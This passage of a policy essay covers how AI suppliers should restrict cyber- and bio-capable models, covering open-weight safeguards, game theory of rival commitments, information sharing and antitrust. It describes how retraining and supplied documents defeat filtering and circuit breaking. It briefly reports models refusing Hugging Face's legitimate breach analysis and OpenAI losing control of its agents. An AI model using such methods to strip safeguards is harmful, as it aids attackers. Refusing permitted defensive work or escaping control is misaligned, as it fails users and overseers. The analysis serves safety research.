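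The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features of its next model, Astra, to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale. A US government order briefly made Anthropic's newest models unavailable in June. In October, Anthropic opened three access tiers that security professionals can apply for.

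Anthropic overestimated how long other companies would take to develop models like Mythos Preview. In June it expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. Anthropic had also found by June that checking and repairing flaws was taking longer than finding them. A supplier that starts a restricted release should therefore fund both the search for flaws and their repair from the beginning.

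### Safeguards that survive a download

People who download a model's weights can remove its filters and refusals, so a safeguard for open weights has to change the model's knowledge or abilities in a way that is hard to reverse.

The simplest approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the milder version, a second model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

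O'Brien and colleagues then acted as attackers and retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text linked to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. This is a large improvement but not an especially high barrier, because each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The public collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

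The filtered models did poorly on biology questions from memory but well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An attacker could therefore also weaken the protection by connecting such a model to a search engine. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much, though this is less reassuring if the model can combine many passages or help carry out a procedure.

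*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. In the same experiments, it stopped models from using dangerous passages that the researchers supplied, which filtering could not do. But retraining on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly weakened it. Combining it with filtering gave better protection against several attacks, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such passages.

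Developers can also confine an ability to one part of a model and remove that part before publishing the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. During training, text on each subject mainly changed its own module. With a module removed, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model trained on filtered data, and was about as hard to retrain on it. The method needed one training run, while filtering needed five, one for each combination of abilities the researchers wanted.

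Removing modules also worked better than filtering when the labels were imperfect. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, a model with modules removed predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model that had done 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Removing modules therefore left less of the restricted knowledge in the model, but still left plenty.

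Roland and colleagues' largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether later training to follow instructions would spread the removed knowledge back into the rest of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses that stage with a method that keeps sending hazardous text to the same removable parts throughout later training, then cuts those parts out of the public model. The developer keeps the complete version for authorised users. If this works at full scale, a supplier could both release open weights and offer trusted access to the removed ability.

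Data filtering has also failed in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites gpt-oss as an example and suggests that results depend on how developers filter. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes failures hard to explain.

### Why cyber skills are harder to remove

Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon comes from a specialised literature, and a developer can remove that knowledge from a model while leaving its other scientific knowledge mostly intact. Hacking depends more on general skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, and no developer wants to remove those skills from a model it hopes to sell to programmers.

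Attack and defence also use the same skills. A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, and often has to build an attack to confirm the flaw is real. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much. They tested their cybersecurity module by measuring how well the model predicted the text of research papers, not whether it could break into computer systems, so their results don't settle the question.

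Facts that a model lacks are also easier to replace in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker can give the model the target's source code or a published security fix, and the model can test an idea on a computer within seconds. A biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to test one. Consistent with this, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor at cyber tasks even after the company filtered the model's training data.

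### What Chinese developers changed in 2026

Four Chinese companies took precautions over their models' cyber abilities in the second half of 2026. Ding and Anderson, who reported the precautions in November, link them to a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

| Company | Model | Precaution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed its security and warned organisations of flaws before publishing the weights in August | The published model kept its cyber abilities |
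| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Left cyber-related data out of training | General skills still support hacking |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced its cyber functions before release | Others may be able to restore them |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Did not publish the weights | Earlier Qwen models remain available |

The export proposal cannot be the whole explanation, since Z.ai acted two months before the ministry announced it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, cited safety, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. Alibaba's decision gives it the most control, but also serves its interest in getting customers to pay for its best model.

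With these changes, other suppliers can expect a longer lag for the next cyber capability, though it is not guaranteed. They also show that a company can keep publishing weights while treating one dangerous ability differently from the rest.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days,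 according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, but Anthropic had not.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses that a closed company might miss. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

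In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little for security, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. An authoritarian government could also build a powerful model and never publish it.

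He proposed instead that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would have to include China to be effective. He thought this was possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

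Both sides have a commercial interest. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from cheap models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But their positions are closer than the public argument suggested. Their most important disagreement is over what should justify a restriction. The letter supports testing but calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants mandatory tests before release. Waiting until a harm has been demonstrated is a poor rule if people cannot recover from it.

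Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a more careful case for waiting. The essay predicts that governments will react strongly to the first serious attacks, long before hacking could make the internet unusable. It is less confident about biology, but argues that AI should make biological attacks twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and serve as a warning. The essay concedes that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the warning might never come.

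This argument is fairly strong for cyber misuse, but for biological misuse it depends on a government being able to act after the warning. The government could ban new releases, but models already on people's computers would keep their abilities, and the ban would not affect a group that had prepared quietly.

### What Hugging Face's experience shows

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in, when American models refused to help, is the clearest example of openness helping a defender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and had to give a model large amounts of real attack code to do it. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked the work. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen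 passwords and other sensitive data in the logs outside the company.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access. Such access solves the problem of refusals only for companies that have already passed the checks when an attack begins, and it doesn't give them the privacy of running the model themselves. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test in advance a model they can run on their own machines.

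Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that strict filters can lock out defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was about four months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Reading logs also takes a less dangerous skill than finding new flaws. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

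### Keeping open models a set distance behind

Some researchers have proposed requiring developers to release open-weight models only when those models trail the best closed ones by a set distance. The public would still get capable open models, and defenders would have time to study each new ability before it became openly available. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes the idea, but reports that by August 2025 OpenAI and Meta already seemed to be moving towards such a gap voluntarily.

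The article's main objection is that a permanent gap would make everyone depend on a few large companies for the best AI. Users couldn't check those models for hidden faults or adapt them freely, and they would have to trust the companies' promises of privacy. By the time of the article, developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama, which suggests that being able to adapt models matters. The article also argues that companies outside AI can reduce the danger, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and that restrictions should be based on strong evidence of harm.

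The concern about power is serious, and the lobbying for Mythos Preview shows what dependence can look like. The article's claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages is out of date, at least for hacking. But the article also supports independent tests before release and a published explanation of each release decision, and both would fit well with Amodei's proposal.

A fixed gap works only if every leading open-weight developer observes it, and it doesn't account for how dangerous the older model is. Six months may give defenders time to repair a great deal of software, but it would not be enough to produce and distribute a vaccine. If the best closed models become extremely dangerous, a model a year behind them may still be too dangerous to publish. A gap is therefore more useful as a minimum waiting period for cyber capabilities than as a general test of safety.

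### A procedure for choosing

A supplier can make the choice by answering three questions in order.

1. **Severity.** What is the worst that one successful user could do, and could the victims recover?
2. **Capability lag.** How soon could attackers use a comparable model without comparable safeguards? The more severe the harm, the more weight the early end of the estimate deserves when planning defences.
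3. **Reversibility.** If the tests have missed something, which forms of access could the supplier still withdraw, and how much harm would happen first?

The supplier should then choose the widest access that would still let it correct likely mistakes in time. A rival's release can change that choice from hosting the model to publishing its weights. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous in a way the tests missed. If it is safe, publishing brings a benefit of 10 and hosting brings 6. If it is dangerous, publishing causes a loss of 200, while hosting causes a loss of only 20 because the supplier can withdraw the model. But if a rival publishes an equivalent model, most of that damage happens regardless, and the supplier's own release adds a loss of only 10 if it publishes and 1 if it hosts.

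| Chance that a rival publishes anyway | Expected value of publishing | Expected value of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −11 | 3.4 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 4.4 |
| 84% | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 8 | 5.3 |

With these invented numbers, publishing is the better choice only if the supplier is more than 84 per cent sure that the rival will release its model. The threshold should be even higher, because the rival's open model would also supply many of the benefits. If two suppliers each use the other's expected release to justify their own, the calculation leaves out the harm they cause together.

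**A cyber capability that rivals will match in five months.** The possible losses are large, but victims can usually restore systems and repair flaws. Defenders can make good use of five months, so the supplier should start with a restricted release and widen it on a schedule:

| Time | Access |
|---|---|
| At once | Maintainers of widely used software and operators of critical services, with money for repairs |
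| Second month | A scanning service that returns flaws and patches to owners of the code |
| Third month | A filtered public service, if the filters pass testing, with fewer restrictions for verified defenders |
| When attackers can use a rival's comparable model | Fast approval for the remaining qualified defenders |
| Afterwards | Open weights, if tests of a modified copy show that they add little to what is already public |

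At the repair rate used above, delaying defenders' access by two months would raise the share of systems still exposed after five months from 18 to 35 per cent. If a rival arrived two months early, 35 per cent of systems would also still be exposed, so the supplier should plan for that possibility.

The supplier could publish weights earlier if it had removed the dangerous part of the capability, but it would have to show that retraining does not restore that part. It probably could not show this for cyber skills with current methods.

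When only one supplier offers a biological capability, people it refuses cannot simply get the capability elsewhere. A single successful attack could also kill a great many people, and neither the deaths nor a release of the model's weights can be undone. Restricting access therefore achieves much more here than in the cyber case.

The supplier should keep the full model on its own service and protect the weights against theft. It can give access to a few laboratories that have a clear medical purpose and existing safety oversight, keep records of their use, and, where possible, return only the results they need. The public can have a version trained without the dangerous material.

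The supplier could consider publishing that version's weights, but only after trying to restore the ability by retraining the model and giving it relevant documents at the same time. That combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested. If the model then gives dangerous help, the supplier should not publish the weights.

The supplier should reconsider a wider release when defences improve or better tests show that it overestimated the danger, not when a preset date arrives. It should not assume that nobody is close to offering the same capability just because it sees no rival. This caution makes work harder for legitimate researchers, so the supplier should publish its criteria for access and let people appeal against a refusal.

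### Signs that the choice was wrong

Some signs suggest that access is too wide, others that it is too narrow or that the schedule no longer fits:

- **A comparable model appears well before the forecast date.** Defenders have less time than planned, so the supplier should speed up their access and the repairs.
- **Partners find flaws much faster than anyone fixes them.** Security groups quoted by CyberScoop warned that attackers using AI could overwhelm organisations in this way. More money for repairs would help more than a longer list of people searching.
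- **Verified defenders turn to rivals' models because of refusals.** The filters are too strict, or approval takes too long.
- **Attackers get dangerous help through vetted accounts.** The supplier should tighten its checks or replace direct access with a service that returns only patches.
- **Outsiders cheaply restore an ability that the supplier removed from published weights.** It cannot recall those copies, but it can hold back the next model, warn defenders and publish how the safeguard failed.
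- **The restrictions stay in place after equivalent weights become public, and the supplier cannot say what misuse they still prevent.** They may now protect its income more than the public.

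## Reaching agreement among competing suppliers

A supplier that keeps strict safeguards may lose customers to competitors that don't, and the attackers it turns away may find help elsewhere. All the suppliers might prefer a market in which everyone is careful, but each has to decide whether to trust the others.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies sell models with the same dangerous capability, and each decides whether to keep strict safeguards. The table shows one company's score for each outcome, counting its profit, its reputation and any misuse it cares about. The other company faces the same scores.

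| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps safeguards | 4 | 0 |
| Company drops them | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will keep safeguards with probability *p*, keeping its own is worth 4*p* and dropping them is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The company therefore keeps its safeguards only if *p* is at least two-thirds. A believable promise may be enough here, because a company that trusts its rival to keep safeguards gains nothing by dropping its own.

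Trust is harder to sustain with more competitors. Suppose a company has five rivals who decide independently, and one careless supplier can spoil the result for everyone, for example by publishing a model's weights. The chance that all five rivals comply must be at least two-thirds, so the company must be about 92 per cent confident that each will comply (0.922^5 is about two-thirds). One doubtful rival can bring the chance below two-thirds. If the company is 98 per cent confident in each of four rivals but 50 per cent confident in the fifth, the chance that all five comply is only 46 per cent.

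If the agreement still worked when one rival cheated, the company would need about 77 per cent confidence in each rival instead of 92 per cent. A law that bound all five would also help, because the company would need only two-thirds confidence in one government's enforcement instead of relying on five separate decisions.

If the reward for dropping safeguards alone rises from 3 to 5, dropping them is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* even if the company is certain that its rival will comply. Both companies therefore drop their safeguards and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping them. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and promises alone can't solve it because each company does better by breaking its promise.

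A penalty for dropping safeguards can lead competing suppliers to keep them. With a penalty of 1.5, a company keeps its safeguards if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. With a penalty above 2, it keeps them whatever it expects the rival to do.

### Which game the companies are playing

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

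Two companies have since slowed down unilaterally, at least briefly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and an open-ended delay to the company's largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitored. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

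These pauses suggest that a company that acts alone does not always fare as badly as the 0 in the table indicates. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, so it was partly protecting itself. Customers' misuse mostly harms other people, so a company has less reason to prevent it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

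### What happens with more competitors

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

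The teams also differ in *enmity*, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing to one another. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and there are *n* teams, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More competitors mean less safety because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and with *n* equal teams that happens one time in *n*. The advantage a team gains by cutting a little safety stays the same.

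If *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for five teams. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five, so better relations between competitors can matter as much as their number.

In this model, information can make the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close together have more reason to cut back on safety. The model fits a race for one decisive prize better than a market where many companies sell models year after year. Still, the result is a reason for competitors to share warnings about attackers more freely than information about who is ahead.

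### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

A *competitor-contingent commitment* is a company's promise whose force depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, contains one that can weaken its safeguards. If another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that field. It sets four conditions:

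1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
2. It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The clause in OpenAI's framework about rivals' releases lets the company reduce its safeguards but not abandon them. This is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, a rival's release can also influence OpenAI less visibly, because its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions don't apply to that judgement.

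Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix then makes promises for three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
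- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

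A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. Being good at hacking is not enough to meet this definition.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a careless rival | OpenAI may loosen safeguards in that field | Two promises to delay may no longer apply |
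| Effect of a careful rival | None under this clause | Anthropic must try to match it, in some cases before continuing |
| Minimum that remains | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | At least its present protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| Outside check | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | Published reasoning; approval by the board and a trust that oversees the company if the argument depends heavily on rivals' risk |

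Both documents may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but the announcement did not mention the clause on rivals. An earlier document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework in force.

Other companies have tied their precautions to rivals' behaviour. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model could leave that category if a rival's model was equally capable. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI helped to produce, the tests for an open-weight model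 depend on how it compares with the best closed models.

### When one supplier has weak safeguards

Suppose a new supplier releases a model with High cyber capability whose safeguards stop 30 per cent of attackers, while OpenAI's stop 90 per cent. Once OpenAI has confirmed this, it could consider relaxing its own safeguards until they stop 40 per cent, which is still more protective than the rival's. Whether it may do so depends on how many attackers switch suppliers.

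Suppose 100 attackers try OpenAI first, and anyone who can get past its safeguards could also get past the new supplier's weaker ones. If everyone OpenAI turns away goes to the new supplier, 70 attackers succeed both before and after OpenAI loosens its safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that the change adds no risk. If only half of those turned away switch, the change raises the number who succeed from 40 to 65, and the second condition should stop OpenAI from making it.

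The outcome therefore depends on a switching rate that nobody has measured well. OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is "meaningful", a term the clause doesn't define. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

If the new supplier's model is also "highly capable", Anthropic no longer has a clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither of its promises to delay applies. A third promise still requires a significant effort if another competitor has a better safeguard, but it doesn't require a delay. Anthropic must still publish its assessment of the risk and keep its biological protections. The policy also says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

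So a single careless supplier can release both companies from their strongest promises, but neither has to become careless. Two companies with OpenAI's clause could not keep lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely, because each must remain more protective than the other. That could happen only if a supplier had no such limit, such as a company that publishes open weights without safeguards.

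### Do such clauses help or start a race downward?

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that some protections may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report it cited, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

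Critics can reply that these clauses turn a rival's bad behaviour into an excuse. A company that wants to loosen its safeguards has a reason to read the evidence about its rivals pessimistically. A careless supplier's reputation also suffers less if respected companies follow its example. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's 2025 framework as better organised than the old one but "not much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

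Game theory gives some support to both sides. In the version of the game where cheating scores 5, a company can deter cheating by threatening to match its rival's behaviour, since a rival that cheats would soon get 2 instead of 5. But this works only on a rival that can see the threat and would suffer from it. A supplier that publishes weights and moves on may not care what OpenAI does next. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the public, because the company would be responding to weak safeguards by weakening its own.

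Promises to match *better* behaviour, like Anthropic's second and third, don't have this drawback. Unconditional promises can also spread to other companies. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that the policy led Anthropic to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also admits that its capability thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but it is more believable because the company also reports failures.

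The best agreement on misuse would probably keep a fixed minimum of safeguards against the worst harms, raise the standard when rivals improve their safeguards, and let suppliers reduce safeguards only after an outsider has confirmed that the reductions add little risk.

### What suppliers can tell one another

Competitors don't need to agree on release dates to make an attacker's move from one supplier to another harder. They can share four kinds of information:

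| What a supplier shares | How others can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on attackers' methods | To recognise the same campaign on their own services | Attackers can change their methods |
| Indicators from banned accounts, such as network addresses or payment details | To check whether the same person has opened an account | Personal data, and mistakes that spread |
| Results of safety tests | To find and repair shared weaknesses | May reveal who is ahead |
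| Notices that a customer was refused trusted access | To ask why before approving the same customer | May lead competitors to exclude someone unfairly |

Refusal notices would resemble the ones arms suppliers send one another to prevent undercutting. They would work best for trusted access, because the supplier has checked who the customer is.

The main existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public. None of the listed members is Chinese, so the forum doesn't include the companies that lead in open weights.

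Some companies also work together directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already public. By September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). The three also plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

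Privacy law limits what companies can share about individuals. In the European Union, a company needs a lawful reason to pass on personal data, must keep it accurate and should share no more than the purpose requires. Sharing names, prompts and payment records therefore raises far more privacy problems than sharing reports about methods.

Sharing bans can also spread mistakes. If a supplier bans 1,000 accounts a month and 5 per cent of the bans are mistaken, 50 customers wrongly lose access to one service. If five other suppliers copy the bans automatically, those customers lose access to all six. Suppliers should therefore check their own evidence before acting on a shared indicator, and customers need a way to get a mistaken ban corrected at every supplier that copied it.

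### What competition law allows

American competition law, mainly the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its purpose. They weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. An agreement to hold back a model limits output, so courts could treat it like price fixing, however good the reason for it.

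Felstead examines four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would pause when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Little, since there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, since a court may see a limit on output |
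| Each company makes an agreement with the same outside auditor | Still present, though independent and objective tests could help the companies' case |
| The law requires a pause | None, since the companies are obeying the law |

A joint promise not to publish weights above a certain capability would probably face the same problem as a joint pause. The wording of an agreement also matters. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to view companies more favorably if they invest together in safety research and set their own timetables than if they agree to slow down.

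American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department's current view is more encouraging.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law allows some cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any leading developer that has a specific concern.

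Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Technical warnings about attackers and weaknesses fit that precedent well. According to Mondaq's analysis, talks about release timing, capabilities or the pace of development come closer to the legal limit.

There is little general guidance on cooperation between competitors. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and had not issued any by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Private parties can also sue. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a case filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. According to the post, the case's weakest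 point is showing that consumers have already suffered measurable harm.

Lawyers disagree about how courts would treat a genuine safety agreement. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition. The article also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they collaborated on cleaner exhausts and then agreed to do no more than the law required. AI suppliers that jointly capped their safeguards could face a similar charge, so each company should decide for itself whether to use a clause like OpenAI's.

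Competing suppliers have the most legal freedom to agree on measures that help with hosted services, such as sharing warnings. Competition law most restricts a joint decision to withhold model weights, although that agreement would do the most to prevent an irreversible release.

### What DNA sellers show about partial agreement

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. A few customers might want genetic material from a dangerous virus, so many sellers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, follow a common screening procedure. The consortium has said its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening costs money and delays orders, so sellers that skip it have an advantage.

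In tests reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 shipped them. The tests show that a voluntary standard can have many members and still stop very few test orders. The fragments were harmless on their own, and the tests don't show that a criminal could have made the virus. Some of the sellers that shipped did screen orders, so the problem was weak screening as well as a lack of screening.

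A hypothetical example shows how the two problems interact. Suppose there are ten sellers, and those that screen stop 95 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker makes up to three attempts, picking a seller at random each time. If the sellers that screen share their refusals, then once one of them refuses a customer, the others do too.

| Sellers that screen | Attacker succeeds, refusals not shared | Attacker succeeds, refusals shared |
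|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten | 56% | 51% |
| All ten | 14% | 5% |

Sharing information about refusals reduces the attacker's chances by almost two-thirds when every seller screens, but by only about a tenth when two sellers don't. An attacker who knows which two don't screen will try them first. Persuading the last careless suppliers of hosted AI to adopt basic safeguards would likewise make information sharing among the others much more useful.

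Buyers can help persuade competing suppliers to agree. A US framework of April 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen, and a presidential order of May 2025 called for a revised version. Such a rule works like the penalty in the two-company game, because a seller that doesn't screen loses business. Governments and large companies could similarly buy AI services only from suppliers that pass a common safety test. This would put less pressure on developers that publish model weights for free, and it wouldn't affect copies already in circulation.

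### Checking that an agreement is kept

An auditor could adapt the test orders for DNA to check hosted models by opening ordinary accounts, sending requests that the suppliers have agreed to refuse, and counting how many get help. Suppose a supplier has promised to refuse at least 95 per cent of these requests, and the auditor sends 100 and investigates if ten or more succeed. A supplier that refuses exactly 95 per cent would face an unnecessary investigation about 3 per cent of the time, while one that refuses only 85 per cent would be investigated about 94 per cent of the time. The auditor must vary the accounts and requests, or the supplier may learn to recognise the test.

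This method can't show what a company does with unreleased models, because checking that requires access inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do inside large banks. According to Holland & Knight, Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Companies can each admit evaluators without agreeing with each other on anything about their products, so this arrangement should raise fewer problems under competition law.

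The closest thing to a general agreement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Donald Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

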